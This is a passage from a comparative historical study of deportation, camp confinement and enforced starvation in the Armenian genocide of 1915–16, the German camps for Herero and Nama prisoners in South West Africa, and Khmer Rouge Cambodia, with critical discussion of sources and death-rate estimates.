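The length of the journey also mattered for deportees who walked. Those from Haçin, in the mountains north of Adana, walked to Aleppo in twelve days without provisions, according to a document in the Krikor Guerguerian archive (*Patriarchate 13*, 2018). They arrived robbed, starving and desperately thirsty. Most adults can survive twelve days of hunger if they can find water, but not two months.

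### Those who did not arrive

Some of the 2,965 people from Harput who did not reach Aleppo were still alive. Kidnappers took women and girls from the convoy almost from the beginning, though the memorandum gives no total for those taken. Stapleton knew of deportees from Erzurum in Mosul, Raqqa, Aleppo and Aintab, so a count in any one of these towns would have missed those in the others.

Many women and children stayed near the roads. The Danish Red Cross worker saw large numbers of them doing farm work in Turkish villages, "practically in the condition of slaves". The authorities had handed them over to Muslim peasants. Turks also took children and girls from the camp at Harput and brought doctors to examine the girls before choosing which to take. 1914-1918-online estimates that hundreds of thousands of Armenian women and children survived in Kurdish, Turkish and Arab families after forced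 conversion.

Some Armenians died even after being abducted. Sukiasyan describes a merchant at Hasançelebi who kept an Armenian girl for two months and then killed her, and a clerk who raped and abandoned two others, both of whom died. In Harput, the governor showed a Danish woman a new orphanage with about 700 well-fed Armenian children. When she returned several days later, only 13 were left. People told her that the authorities had drowned the others in a lake.

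These different fates make the 1917 count hard to interpret. Sarafian's map of the same data (2011) puts the number of Armenians unaccounted for at 841,161. *Talaat Pasha's Black Book*, published by the Armenian Revolutionary Federation (ARF) in 2018, assumes that the vast majority of the missing were killed or died during the deportations, though it acknowledges that some people fled from Van and Erzurum. Sarafian thinks that about 150,000 Armenians escaped from the empire and that thousands of them later died of privation and disease. He adds that Muslim households took in many thousands of women and children. Most of the missing probably died, but the table alone does not show how many.

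### Bribes, refusals and hiding places

Some deportees paid to have their lives spared, though those they paid often broke the agreement. At Hasançelebi, the administrator freed 18 to 20 men from one convoy for five gold coins each and released a similar number without payment. Another convoy paid 500 gold coins for about 500 prisoners. Officials released some of them and let the convoy leave, but stopped it two or three hours later and demanded two more coins per person. They then freed about 100 men and killed around 300.

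Other men hid under carpets and blankets while women sat on top of them. A few dressed as women and held babies as if nursing them. Wives whose husbands were hiding wept loudly so that the searchers would think the men were already under arrest.

Converting to Islam sometimes saved deportees. After killing the men of a convoy from Samsun, the authorities at Hasançelebi locked up about 100 women, and an official offered to free those who converted. About 35 refused, and guards led them to a ravine but spared them in the end. Elsewhere conversion only delayed deportation. A refugee from Harput reported that the authorities had deported even Armenians who had been Muslims since the massacres of 1895.

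Some officials objected to the deportations. According to Stapleton, Tahsin, the governor of Erzurum, received definite orders to kill all the Armenians and refused, but was overruled. He still ordered the people of the town to leave. Sabit, the governor at Harput, told him that 25,000 or 30,000 deportees had gone there from Erzurum. In telegrams of 24 and 27 June, Tahsin complained that these were people, not money, and that a difference of 5,000 mattered. He asked whether Sabit was treating the question so lightly because somebody had already decided to annihilate them all. The exchange survives in another document from the Guerguerian archive, *Deportation 22* (2018).

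Stapleton was on good terms with Tahsin and may have judged him kindly. Even so, Tahsin's reluctance seems to have given the townspeople time to pack and an escort as far as Erzincan, though it did not save many of them. When Russian troops took Erzurum in February 1916, Stapleton counted 22 Armenians in a town where 20,000 had lived. A Russian relief worker put the number between 80 and 130. Eighteen of Stapleton's 22 were girls whom he and his wife had sheltered with Tahsin's permission.

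An official's dismissal is not good evidence that he resisted the deportations. In July 1915 the government dismissed Vasfi, the official in charge of the district around Hasançelebi, just as the convoys were arriving. He may have lacked zeal, but Sukiasyan thinks it more likely that he had quarrelled with others over the deportees' property. The evidence of resistance is much clearer in Kütahya, where the governor, Faik Ali, refused to deport the Armenians there. Almost all of them were still at home in 1917, and the province also took in several hundred deportees from Bursa and Izmit.

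Foreigners had some influence too. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that the Ottoman authorities generally avoided mass deportations from Istanbul and Izmir, partly to hide their crimes from foreign observers. In Erzurum, the German consul sent sacks of bread by car to the deportees camped outside the city. But at Harput the governor refused to let American missionaries open an orphanage for Armenian children, and an hour later officials announced that all the remaining Armenians had to leave.

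Kurdish villagers in Dersim, the mountain country to the north, took in many people from Harput. The government had little power there. It could not even conscript the Kizilbash, a religious minority in these mountains, and was still preparing an expedition to force them into the army when the Russians advanced. The introduction to Bryce's Erzurum chapter accuses the tribes of Dersim of helping to destroy the Armenians, so they evidently did not all behave alike.

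## Confinement without food or shelter (Syria and German South West Africa)

Most of the Armenians who reached Syria camped on open ground outside towns and along the Euphrates, in tents they had sewn from rags or taken from the dead. In the autumn of 1915 Şükrü Kaya, the official in charge of the deportation programme, issued 56 articles that treated them as settlers. He promised tents and later houses, farmland and livestock, food from properly staffed stores, and rest and medicine for the sick. *The Meskeneh Concentration Camp, 1915-1917* (Mouradian, 2015) compares these promises with survivors' memoirs.

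German diplomats called the camps in Syria *Konzentrationslager* (concentration camps), the word Germans had used ten years earlier for the camps that held Herero and Nama prisoners in South West Africa. The word did not yet have the meaning the Nazi camps gave it. In both systems, hungry people could neither feed themselves nor leave. The Germans put their prisoners to work, whereas the Ottomans had no use for most of the deportees and kept moving them on.

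### Too many people for the desert

Ras al-Ayn, on the railway, and Deir ez-Zor, on the Euphrates, were in the district of Zor, which was mostly desert. People could farm only along two rivers, where land was already scarce. In May 1915 the Interior Ministry forbade settling Armenians within 25 km of any railway. Kaiser (2025) points out in *Rasulain and the Arada Steppe during the Armenian Genocide* that the ban ruled out nearly all the region's cities, where deportees might have found work.

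In July the ministry added that Armenians must not exceed 10 per cent of the settled Muslim population, but in Zor they had already passed 15 per cent. In August officials counted 2,990 Muslims in and around Ras al-Ayn, most of them nomads, so the rule allowed fewer than 300 Armenians there. By the end of December about 21,500 Armenians were camped there.

A conference in Aleppo in November had made the crowding worse. Cemal, whose Fourth Army controlled most of the region, presided. The officials agreed to stop deportations from the western provinces for the winter, which would have eased the crowding, but they also decided to clear Aleppo and the nearby transit camps. Trains then carried deportees to Ras al-Ayn, from where they were supposed to walk to the Euphrates.

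By late November the district held some 40,000 deportees, about four-fifths of them women and children. Even those who found land would have needed food for the six months before their first harvest, and they had no animals to pull a plough. In December the town of Deir ez-Zor had enough grain for six weeks. The central government reserved state-owned grain there for the army, forbade its sale, and ordered officials to hand over any surplus. Farmers had already eaten their seed, and in January a drought set in. The government was taking food out of a famine area while sending more people into it. Up to 200 people a day were reportedly dying in Deir ez-Zor, whose population had doubled to 30,000.

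### How a few officials ran a camp

The camps were cheap to run because the deportees did much of the work and paid many of the bribes that kept officials interested. According to Mouradian, a camp usually stood within an hour's walk of a town or village. Gendarmes guarded the roads and bridges between the two, and officials told local people to catch or report any Armenian they saw. Inside the camp, the director picked guards from the deportees and an Armenian head guard to command them. Other deportees buried the dead or drove carts. People competed for these jobs because they brought privileges and could postpone a man's own deportation.

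At Meskeneh, where the road from Aleppo meets the Euphrates, the central authorities gave the camp director four deputies when the number of deportees surged in early 1916. A German diplomat who passed through that February estimated that more than 10,000 people were living there in over 2,000 tents. He saw no latrines, and his carriage had to drive through a broad belt of excrement around the camp. Dysentery, typhus and typhoid spread among the deportees.

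Supply officials often gave out nothing for weeks and sold the food meant for the deportees. Gendarmes brought in flour to sell, and Arab women sold food at inflated prices. Children without money begged, or ate grass and earth. Deportees also paid to stay where they were, because the next camp downstream was usually worse. Six families from Konya and elsewhere pooled 100 liras to pay the director to deport them last, which gained them about six weeks.

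The desert made escape dangerous. Gurji Ananian, a deportee from Marash, left Meskeneh with 34 others and tried to get back to Aleppo. Arabs robbed them twice, and after a week gendarmes caught them and dragged them back. Ananian tried again and reached Aleppo, but on the way people beat him and nearly buried him alive.

The director, Hussein Avni, claimed that 110,934 deportees had passed through Meskeneh by April 1916, of whom 80,000 had died, 28,834 had gone on to other camps and 2,100 remained. These figures add up exactly, but the death toll is suspiciously round compared with the others. He gave the figures after the war in return for a promise that a survivor would not testify against him. A Turkish military pharmacist put the number buried at 55,000 by July 1916, and Auguste Bernau, a German oil company employee who visited soon afterwards, estimated 60,000. The writer Aram Andonian,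 who was interned there, reported 300 to 500 deaths a day. At that rate, 55,000 people would have died in about four to six months, which fits the period when the camp was largest. The two lower estimates therefore seem more credible than the director's.

### A governor who tried to feed people

Ali Suad, the Arab governor of Zor, at first treated the settlement programme as genuine. In May 1915 he proposed buying tents from local tribes, found housing for 250 families and asked for farm tools, because officials had confiscated the deportees' own. In August he wanted 4,000 houses before winter. The ministry refused him draught animals and seed. It paid for part of his settlement work, but Kaiser calls the sums grossly insufficient.

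At Ras al-Ayn, Suad had deportees build a military hospital and let wealthier Armenians build a new quarter, which they named Suadiye after him. In Deir ez-Zor he opened an orphanage for more than 500 children, partly with money from local people and other deportees. When Bedouins robbed and killed Armenians near Ras al-Ayn, he had gendarmes behead the culprits and parade their heads through the village. After that, guards on the road to Deir ez-Zor were afraid to arrive with anyone missing, in case Suad accused them of murder.

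Suad also had a private interest in the deportees' labour. He and several associates acquired about 1,500 hectares of steppe at Arada, east of Ras al-Ayn. Kaiser suspects that he helped finance the purchase with embezzled relief money or extortion. One of the associates, the merchant George Sukkar, recruited Armenians to farm the land. Landowners in the area usually paid such labourers only enough food to survive, but moving to a farm got people out of the camp and gave them food and drinkable water, which probably kept some of them alive for a few more months.

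None of this was nearly enough to feed the whole camp. Hundreds of people a day were dying in and around Ras al-Ayn, mostly from hunger and disease. Sukkar caught typhus while helping deportees and died early in 1916.

The central authorities undid most of Suad's work without openly punishing him. Suleiman Agha, the leader of Chechens who claimed part of the Arada land, petitioned several ministries, accusing Suad of working with Armenian revolutionaries. The Interior Ministry ordered an investigation. By the end of March 1916, a month into the new financial year, Suad had received no new money for the deportees or even for running his district. Talat then sent a small sum and pressed him to move the Armenians on to Mosul. At the end of April the ministry promoted Suad to deputy governor of Baghdad. His successor in Zor, Zeki, already had a reputation for torturing Armenians.

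### The march to Mosul and the massacres of 1916

Talat had ordered all the Armenians at Ras al-Ayn to Mosul in January. The army reserved the direct road for its own transport, so the deportees had to take a route with no settlements and carry all their food, which Suad had no money to buy. In one week of January his officials sent off 4,000 people, but almost 7,000 others arrived in the district.

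Many more left Deir ez-Zor in the spring. Fridtjof Nansen, a Norwegian explorer who worked for refugees at the League of Nations, writes in *Armenia and the Near East* (1928) that on 15 April 1916 the authorities sent 19,000 people in four groups towards Mosul, 300 km across the desert. Only 2,500 of them, or 13 per cent, arrived on 22 May, after 37 days at about 8 km a day, almost as slow as the convoy from Harput. Nansen reports that guards or others had sold some of the women and girls to Bedouins and that the rest of the missing had died of hunger and thirst. He does not explain how anyone counted them, and since the deportees left in four groups, some may have arrived on other days. Not all of the 16,500 missing can therefore be counted as deaths, but Kaiser also finds that relatively few Armenians reached the province of Mosul.

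At Ras al-Ayn, the promise to send deportees to Mosul became a cover for massacring them. In March the government replaced the local governor, whom deportees had praised for his fairness, with Kerim Refi, a fanatical party member. Control of Zor passed to the Sixth Army from Cemal, who had used his authority to protect deportees from wholesale massacre. Refi sent off his first convoy on 30 March, and its guards soon came back carrying the deportees' clothes.

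Refi then emptied the camp by sending out 300 to 500 people a day, whom squads killed on a river bank about 10 km away. Earlier convoys really had set out for Mosul, which probably explains why the first victims went without resistance. By the end of April the killers had murdered about 12,000 of at least 14,000 deportees. In late May they killed most of the others, including the farmhands and builders whose work had protected them until then. Nearly all the local Chechen men and older boys, fewer than 300 in total, took part. A few Chechens hid Armenians instead.

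The killing moved down to the Euphrates that summer. Nansen writes that the authorities deported 20,000 people to Deir ez-Zor in July. According to a German officer he cites, only a few artisans remained eight weeks later. Circassian bands had killed the others in groups of two or three hundred. Estimates of the total vary widely. Mouradian writes in his study of Meskeneh that gendarmes and Circassians massacred more than 200,000 people around Ras al-Ayn and Deir ez-Zor, but his *Genocide and Humanitarian Resistance in Ottoman Syria, 1915-1916* refers only to tens of thousands.

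Mouradian argues that the government had expected hunger and disease to kill the remaining deportees, and turned to massacre in early 1916 because too many were still alive. Kaiser puts more weight on administrative preparation, such as replacing officials and transferring the district to another army. The two explanations are compatible, and under both, confinement without food killed very many people in Syria but the perpetrators did not consider it enough.

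### The Aleppo relief network

So many deportees had survived partly because of relief work in Aleppo, a city with about 10,000 Armenian residents. On 24 May 1915, days after the first deportees arrived, the Armenian Apostolic Church there set up a Council for Refugees. The Catholic and Protestant Armenian churches ran their own relief work and coordinated with the council. Mouradian has traced the council's work through its minutes and ledgers.

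The council began by listing the refugees in the city, 781 in all, and gave each of them bread and a few small coins a day. It lent money to families who had been well off, assuming that they would soon get back what they had left at home. It paid for this from the church's bank account, a grant of 300 liras from the Catholicosate of Cilicia (the seat of a senior Armenian church leader), and donations. The Apostolic Church had no branch in Deir ez-Zor, so by the end of May the council had arranged to send 40 liras there through the Armenian Catholics, who had offices in both places and kept in touch by telegraph. At this stage the council worked openly, with the permission of Aleppo's governor, Celal.

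That autumn the government appointed a hostile governor, banished the head of the Catholicosate to Jerusalem, arrested community leaders and closed the city to new convoys. Much of the network then went underground. Because guards let traders into the camps, Armenians disguised themselves as merchants to smuggle in food and medicine. Bernau, the oil company employee, secretly took money to Meskeneh in the late summer of 1916. The Swiss missionary Beatrice Rohner used money from the US embassy and other donors to take more than 1,000 children into two orphanages in Aleppo. The German consulate offered Suad 50 liras for relief, and he had to ask the ministry whether he could accept it.

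The network also hid people in Aleppo or found them work that protected them. Elmasd Santoorian, an Armenian who had survived typhus and become head nurse of a military hospital, got dozens of women jobs there. At Meskeneh, Naim Sefa, a deputy director, sold families a way back to Aleppo, and each family took an Armenian writer or teacher along in its carriage. When the police caught one of these escapees, Sefa went to prison for many days but did not name the others.

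Deportees in the camps wrote news-sheets about convoys, officials and attacks on the road. Orphans carried messages between camps, sometimes written on their backs under a layer of dirt. The journey from Meskeneh to Deir ez-Zor and back took them twelve days because they had to stop and beg for food. One sheet warned readers not to go downstream, though few of them had any choice.

Mouradian criticises other historians for giving missionaries and consuls most of the credit for relief. The early evidence supports him, since the American consul, Jesse Jackson, himself reported in June 1915 that local Armenians were looking after the deportees. Foreigners later became more important as sources of money, but Armenians still did most of the dangerous work of distributing it.

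The network was never large enough to feed the camps. By October 1915, 30,000 deportees were waiting in Aleppo alone to be moved on. The guards who robbed the Harput convoy charged at least one lira for a cup of water, so the 40 liras for Deir ez-Zor would have bought at most 40 cups from them. Smuggled bread also could not stop a deportation or a massacre. In February 1916 the Interior Ministry banned foreigners and non-Muslim merchants from the areas where it had sent Armenians, which removed witnesses and made smuggling harder.

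Several thousand deportees nevertheless survived the war in Rakka, on the Euphrates between Meskeneh and Deir ez-Zor. A local survey counted 8,000 Armenians there in 1916, and Bernau estimated 5,000 or 6,000. The governor had obtained houses for the poorest, who lived in groups of 50 or 60 and did not have to march again.

### Prison labour in German South West Africa

The German camps, ten years earlier, held mainly people who had surrendered. *The angel of death has descended violently among them* (Erichsen 2005) dates the policy of confining them to January 1905, after Berlin had overruled Trotha's order to shoot returning Herero. By February 1906 the army held 13,040 prisoners, about three-quarters of them women and children. The largest camps were at Windhoek, Okahandja, Karibib, Swakopmund and Lüderitz.

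Bachmann, in *Genocidal Empires*, contrasts the German camps in South West Africa with the British camps of the South African War. The British interned Boer families to stop them from supplying fighters who were still in the field. In South West Africa, Herero families had moved with their fighters and surrendered with them, so the camps brought little military advantage. The Germans wanted to control and punish the Herero, and they needed workers. Erichsen writes that prisoners had to do hard, unpaid work whatever their age, sex or health. Bachmann says they received some pay, at a rate set by the administration, but he agrees that the work was excessive and often came with abuse.

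At Swakopmund, prisoners replaced machines and draught animals in the harbour, which had silted up during the war. In 1905, 443 Herero worked there. Teams of eight women pulled railway trucks and loaded donkey carts, sometimes to a depot 9 or 10 km away, while overseers whipped them. According to the missionary Heinrich Vedder, whom Kalb quotes, the shifts lasted from early morning until late at night. The prisoners slept behind a double barbed-wire fence, in shelters of sackcloth and thin strips of wood.

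The Herero had come from the hot interior, many of them already starving, to a cold and foggy coast. Vedder heard them say, "the cold is killing me", and reported that people caught pneumonia overnight and were dead by morning. The town's death register also lists exhaustion, bronchitis, heart disease and scurvy. Between late January and mid-June 1905, 583 Herero died there, as many as thirty a day. The death count had reached 1,811 by March 1906.

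The army also supplied prisoners to private companies. The shipping company Woermann had its own camp at Swakopmund, and a railway contractor, Lenz, had 1,230 prisoners in August 1906, including 282 children. Some prisoners escaped to Walvis Bay, a British enclave down the coast. Nine broke through a cement floor and crawled out under the sand. A German newspaper wrote that it was useless to chase them because they had only a short distance to go. In Syria, people who got past the guards usually still had to cross days of desert.

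### How many prisoners died

The colonial administration burned the army's camp files in 1915, before South African troops could capture them. Historians therefore depend heavily on an army report of March 1908, which survives in Berlin. According to the report, 7,682 of 17,000 prisoners, or 45.2 per cent, had died by March 1907. It also gives much lower average rates for each camp. Bachmann takes these as the share of all prisoners who died, and cannot reconcile them with the overall figure of 45 per cent.

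The averages make sense as monthly rates. Swakopmund's was 6.2 per cent. If only 6.2 per cent of its prisoners had died in all, its 1,811 deaths would imply about 29,000 prisoners, more than the army held in the whole colony. A monthly rate also fits the figures for Nama prisoners on Shark Island, the camp at Lüderitz. At their average of 10.1 per cent a month, about 53 per cent would have died in seven months. The army recorded a loss of 57 per cent there between September 1906 and March 1907.

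| Camp | Average monthly death rate | Worst month | Deaths in that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windhoek | 4.2% | September 1906 | 752 of 4,002 |
| Okahandja | 3.1% | June 1905 | 138 of 2,411 |
| Swakopmund | 6.2% | June 1905 | 165 of 976 |
| Shark Island (Nama) | 10.1% | December 1906 | 276 of 1,464 |
| Karibib | 1.3% | not recorded | not recorded |

The overall rate of 45.2 per cent is probably too high, because the army seems to have counted too few prisoners. The historian Jonas Kreienbaum, whose work Bachmann discusses, estimates that about 25,000 people passed through the camps, which would lower the rate to 31 per cent. Bachmann prefers the army's total, partly because another document mentions 16,400 prisoners in December 1906. But the army used that figure to argue against reducing its troops, so it presumably meant living prisoners who needed guarding. By then more than 2,500 others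 had died at Swakopmund and Windhoek alone. The camps must therefore have held at least 19,000 people in total, and unless the army missed many deaths, about 30 to 40 per cent of them died.

### Shark Island

Shark Island was a bare rock off Lüderitz, joined to the town by a wooden bridge. German medical officers described constant sandy wind and night mists so thick that everything was dripping by morning. Herero prisoners arrived first, in 1905. In September 1906 the army added about 1,790 Nama, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. Many of the Nama had surrendered after Estorff, the officer who had opposed Trotha's policy in the Omaheke, promised them their freedom. The new governor, Friedrich von Lindequist, rejected the agreement because he wanted to break up the Nama as organised communities.

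Most of the Nama died of scurvy, a vitamin C deficiency that can kill people who have enough to eat if their food contains too little fresh produce or fresh meat. This may explain why the missionary Emil Laaf described the rations as fairly large while about fifty prisoners a week were dying. But many prisoners also received too little food. The army gave each head of a family one worker's ration to share with the others. On the mainland, several members of a family could earn rations by working, but on the island many women and children had no man with them, and many prisoners were too weak to work. The colonial government had also reduced the meat ration.

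At the mission camps inland, people could gather wild food, and officials cut their rations for that reason. Nothing grew on Shark Island, and the prisoners there lacked fresh food. Scurvy killed 66 of them in September 1906 and 247 in January 1907. Lüderitz, the port within sight of the island, had fresh food, and Bachmann found no scurvy deaths among the Germans there during those months.

An army report counted 1,032 deaths among 1,795 prisoners. The Mail & Guardian cites Estorff's later total of about 1,700 deaths since the camp opened, 1,203 of them Nama. The figure of 1,203 fits better than 1,032 with the 573 survivors officials counted in late April 1907. If it is right, two-thirds of the Nama on the island died in about seven months.

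Missionaries had told senior officers about the deaths in December 1906. The army reported to its own headquarters and assumed that the civilian district office was informing the governor, while the district office assumed that the army was doing so. Oskar Hintrager, the deputy governor, knew of some reports but later claimed that he had not felt entitled to interfere in military matters.

In April 1907 Estorff, then commander of the colonial army, moved the prisoners to the mainland on his own authority. He told Berlin that he would not be responsible for "such hangman services". The colonial government wanted them back on the island and, by his account, pointed out that England had let 10,000 women and children die in its South African camps. Officials expected 123 of the 573 survivors to die soon. In late September, 472 were still alive. Even if all the others had died, the monthly death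 rate would have fallen from about 10 per cent on the island to about 4 per cent on the mainland. The Germans ended the Herero's status as prisoners of war in April 1908.

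## Control of rations and labour (Cambodia, 1975–1979)

Cambodia normally fed its people well, unlike the Omaheke and the Syrian desert, which could not have fed the people whom soldiers drove into them. Before 1970 the average Cambodian ate about 600 grams of rice a day, roughly 100 grams more than people in most other rice-growing countries. When a harvest was poor, there were still fish in the rivers and wild food in the forests. The legal scholar Randle DeFalco, in *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia*, finds no other severe famine in the country's modern history. Survivors of the Khmer Rouge rarely use the Khmer word for famine, *turaphik*, which suggests drought or flood. They say *bong-ot*, which means to starve or to withhold food.

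### War damage and the emptying of the cities

By 1975 five years of civil war had cut rice production by 84 per cent, according to official figures. These probably exaggerate the fall, because farmers were smuggling rice to Vietnam. American bombing killed many of the oxen and water buffalo that farmers needed for ploughing, because villagers running for shelter had no time to move the slow animals. The Khmer Rouge had cut the capital off from the countryside, and the government fed the city almost entirely with American airdrops.

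The Khmer Rouge began emptying Phnom Penh in April 1975 and Battambang, the second-largest city, three days later. They also expelled all foreigners, including the staff of the organisations that had been bringing in food. Party leaders later said they had moved people to the countryside because the capital had no food. This was partly true, but Heuveline thinks the motive was probably political, and a government worried about hunger would hardly have expelled the aid workers. A former commerce minister, Van Rith, recalled that Pol Pot turned down Mao's offer of rice and asked only for two million hoes. China did send some rice in 1975 and 1976, but DeFalco thinks the regime probably wanted it as seed.

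In May, the leaders decided to abolish money, organise the villages into cooperatives and make people eat together. They closed the banks, sometimes by destroying them, and abolished markets, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. A family with savings could buy nothing, and no trader could bring rice to a district that had run short. Country Studies' *The Economy under the Khmer Rouge, 1975-79* reports that workers received food rations as pay, so whoever controlled the rations decided whether a family ate.

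Many evacuees went hungry and fell ill in 1975, but there was no widespread famine that year. The state left most of the small harvest with the people who had grown it and had not yet imposed communal eating everywhere. Mass starvation began in 1976 and became much worse around the end of that year. If war damage had been the main cause of the famine, 1975 would probably have been the worst year.

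### Quotas for a harvest nobody could grow

The leaders wanted to industrialise quickly without foreign aid, and they planned to pay for it by exporting rice. They therefore demanded an average harvest of three tonnes per hectare, almost three times the existing yield. Cambodian farmers had never come close to this. Even in 2006, after more than a decade of peace and heavy investment, they harvested only about 2.5 tonnes per hectare.

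In August 1976 the party drafted a Four-Year Plan that forecast 26.7 million tonnes of rice for 1977–80. The party planned to export 7 million tonnes of this for 1.4 billion dollars. For comparison, Cambodia grew 1.8 million tonnes in 1985. The party never published the plan and carried out little of it, but it did impose the three-tonne target. Pol Pot thought growing the rice would be easier than winning the war had been.

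The party set its quotas as fixed amounts based on the expected harvest, not as a share of what farmers actually grew. Suppose it expected three tonnes from a hectare and demanded one, leaving the farmers two. If the field yielded only 1.2 tonnes, they would keep 200 kilograms, a tenth of what the planners had assumed.

The quotas were highest in the Northwest, the country's main rice-growing region, which the party expected to supply 30 per cent of all rice for export. Survivors interviewed for *Organizing the Revolutionary State* (Jacobs 2019), a study of how communes differed under the Khmer Rouge, said that officials in some places demanded five or six tonnes per hectare. To provide the labour, the party ordered another 500,000 to 800,000 "new people", the evacuated town dwellers, into the region in 1976. The villages they were sent to had no houses or food for them.

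The state took unmilled rice from all over the country to warehouses near Phnom Penh, where workers milled and packed it for the port of Kampong Som. Ros Suoy, who worked at two of the warehouses, told the Cambodian–UN tribunal in 2013 that he often had to keep four or five mills running constantly. His warehouse sent salt and cement back to the countryside, but no rice.

Nobody knows how much rice Cambodia exported. Surviving papers record a shipment of 5,000 tonnes to Madagascar and an offer of 50,000 tonnes to North Korea. In January 1977 Phnom Penh radio announced that the country was preparing 150,000 tonnes for export. That would have given nearly 700,000 people the prewar 600 grams a day for a year. Divided among the whole population of some 7.5 million, it comes to only about 55 grams a person per day, so the announced exports alone cannot explain why people went from a full bowl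 of rice to watery gruel. The state also took rice for its troops and officials, and harvests were poor.

### Communal kitchens and the ban on foraging

The Khmer Rouge made it a crime to look for other food, as people in the countryside usually do when a harvest fails. They forbade private vegetable gardens, and because all natural resources now belonged to the revolution, they also banned fishing, hunting and gathering wild plants. In 1976 Pol Pot suggested turning many tonnes of fish from the Tonle Sap, the great lake and river in the middle of the country, into fertiliser.

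By early 1977 the party had set up communal kitchens throughout the country. The movement's officials, known as cadres, confiscated pots and pans so that nobody could cook at home. This also made the ban on foraging easier to enforce. A woman who had secretly dug up roots no longer had a pot to cook them in and could not hide the smoke. In one slogan, the party counted "those who boil rice in secret" among the enemies of the revolution.

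DeFalco tells the story of Sung Phareth, who was eleven when the Khmer Rouge came to power. They put her in a children's unit that carried earth for a dam. Because the dam was an important project, the children got rice and salt twice a day, sometimes with fish, but Phareth was always hungry. Her grandmother, too old to work, stayed in the village with Phareth's two little sisters but was too weak from hunger to watch them properly. Phareth learned only later that the girls had eaten earth, swollen up and died.

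Cadres searched the houses in the village every three days. They took the family's only cooking pot and the medicine the grandmother had hidden. An aunt secretly exchanged the last of the family's gold for three cans of rice, but the grandmother refused to eat it and died within a week. Meanwhile, the local cadres had plenty to eat and their own cook.

Hospitals did little to help people who fell ill. The regime had killed many doctors, and others hid their profession. Teenage girls with at most a few months' training handed out pellets of roots and bark, which patients called "rabbit droppings", or used dirty needles to inject people with coconut juice. Cadres often accused the sick of pretending. In 1977, hospital staff told one patient, whose knees looked bigger than her head, that she had an illness of "consciousness".

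### Work on dams and canals

The party hoped to store monsoon water and grow a second rice crop in the dry season, which Cambodia had never done on a large scale. It put people to work building dams, dikes and canals by hand, without trained engineers. They worked ten to fourteen hours a day, and sometimes past midnight at harvest time if the moon was bright enough.

An estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people worked on Trapeang Thma, one of the largest dams, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *KR dam site took all hope*, a report on tribunal testimony. Son Sophan, an evacuee from Phnom Penh, testified that he got thin gruel there instead of rice.

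Much of this work was useless. Khieu Samphan, one of the most senior leaders, said in 1977 that it did not matter if the dams and reservoirs lasted only five or ten years, because by then the country would be richer and more skilled. Many of them failed in the annual floods, and by one estimate 70 to 80 per cent were unusable by the mid-1980s. The party also had workers reshape rice fields into one-hectare squares, and the new banks often blocked existing irrigation channels. The workers were burning far more energy than before and eating less, often without adding anything to the next harvest.

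### What a ration was worth

Uncooked white rice contains about 360 kilocalories per 100 grams, so the prewar 600 grams would have supplied about 2,160 kilocalories a day, not counting fish and vegetables. DeFalco also gives 2,000 kilocalories as the typical Cambodian's entire diet, which conflicts with the rice figure unless the rice was unmilled or the two figures describe different periods.

Someone who carries earth for ten hours or more a day needs more than the 2,400 kilocalories required for normal activity, perhaps 3,000 for a small adult. The table compares this requirement with several rations. The amounts of rice in the last two rows are guesses, since nobody weighed what went into the gruel.

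| Daily ration | White rice | Energy | Share of a labourer's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewar average, if milled | 600 g | 2,160 kcal | 72% |
| Official ration of 850 g, if milled | 850 g | 3,060 kcal | 102% |
| Official ration of 850 g, if unmilled | 550 g | 1,980 kcal | 66% |
| Two ladles of gruel | 100 g | 360 kcal | 12% |
| One cup of rice among 25 people, twice a day | 20 g | 72 kcal | 2% |

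Officially, every Cambodian was entitled to about 850 grams of rice a day, and the leaders planned to provide daily desserts by 1979. The rice was probably unmilled, since Ros Suoy testified that the state milled rice only for export. The same weight of white rice would just about have fed a labourer, but milling removes about a third of the weight, so even the full ration would have left a labourer about a third short unless there was plenty of other food.

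Survivors from many parts of the country remember two small ladles of watery rice or corn gruel a day, sometimes with salt or water spinach and occasionally a little meat or fish. If this contained 100 grams of rice, which seems a generous estimate, a labourer would have fallen more than 2,600 kilocalories short each day and at first lost about a kilogram of body fat every three days. Nobody could have survived like this for more than a few months, so the many people who lived through three years of Khmer Rouge rations must have eaten better at certain times of year, such as after the harvest, or found food elsewhere.

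The last row comes from Kanchor, a commune in the Northwest, where survivors told Jacobs that the kitchen used one cup of rice for 25 people. That is hardly better than no food, so either the figure describes only the worst weeks or people also had other food.

### Why officials handed over the rice

The leadership recorded how much rice each region delivered but had no system for checking how much people ate. An official who delivered too little risked arrest, so the safest course was to report a good harvest, send the rice that such a harvest would have yielded, and feed the villagers whatever was left. Each false report also made the target look more reasonable.

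Districts that reported meeting their targets could win an honorary flag, and Tram Kak in the south-west received one in June 1977. The Phnom Penh Post's *Docs detail Tram Kak security apparatus* describes district records that lawyers presented to the tribunal. They show that complaining about the lack of food was one of the reasons officials had people sent to the local security centre, where thousands of prisoners died.

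Mentioning hunger was just as dangerous for party members. In mid-1976 Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, visited the Northwest and found people without homes working in the sun, many of them ill with diarrhoea and malaria. She concluded that enemy agents had infiltrated the party there. A purge followed, and interrogators tortured local officials into confessing that they had sabotaged the rice crop. In the North, the new regional secretary, Ke Pauk, reported to the leadership that "the enemy" was complaining about starvation. He had already arrested some former cooperative chiefs.

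Interrogators sometimes blamed officials for letting people starve as well as for missing rice. Mok Heng, who was responsible for delivering a district's rice, entered the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh in March 1977. Interrogators there made him confess to causing starvation by letting evacuees stay at home and eat, which supposedly made the other villagers work less. The accepted remedy for famine was to follow the party's policy more strictly, which meant delivering the rice.

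In December 1976 a senior leader, probably Pol Pot, admitted at a party meeting that three-quarters of the country had failed to build up enough food for the people. He explained that the party's policy had not yet reached everyone. At the same meeting, the leaders estimated the country's surplus at 247,000 tonnes of milled rice and planned a surplus of 841,000 tonnes for the next year.

Philip Short, a biographer of Pol Pot, told the tribunal that the leaders had not set out to control people with starvation rations. He said they had failed to supervise local officials, who cut the rations to meet the demands for rice. This fits the way the quotas worked, but it makes the leaders sound more passive than they were, since they supervised local officials closely enough to kill many who were too lenient.

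### Jacobs's study of 25 communes

Conditions still varied widely from place to place. Jacobs spent sixteen months in Cambodia and interviewed about 100 survivors and former officials in 25 communes (groups of villages). She asked where people had slept, who decided on the rations, whether they could fish or keep gardens, and how often they saw their families.

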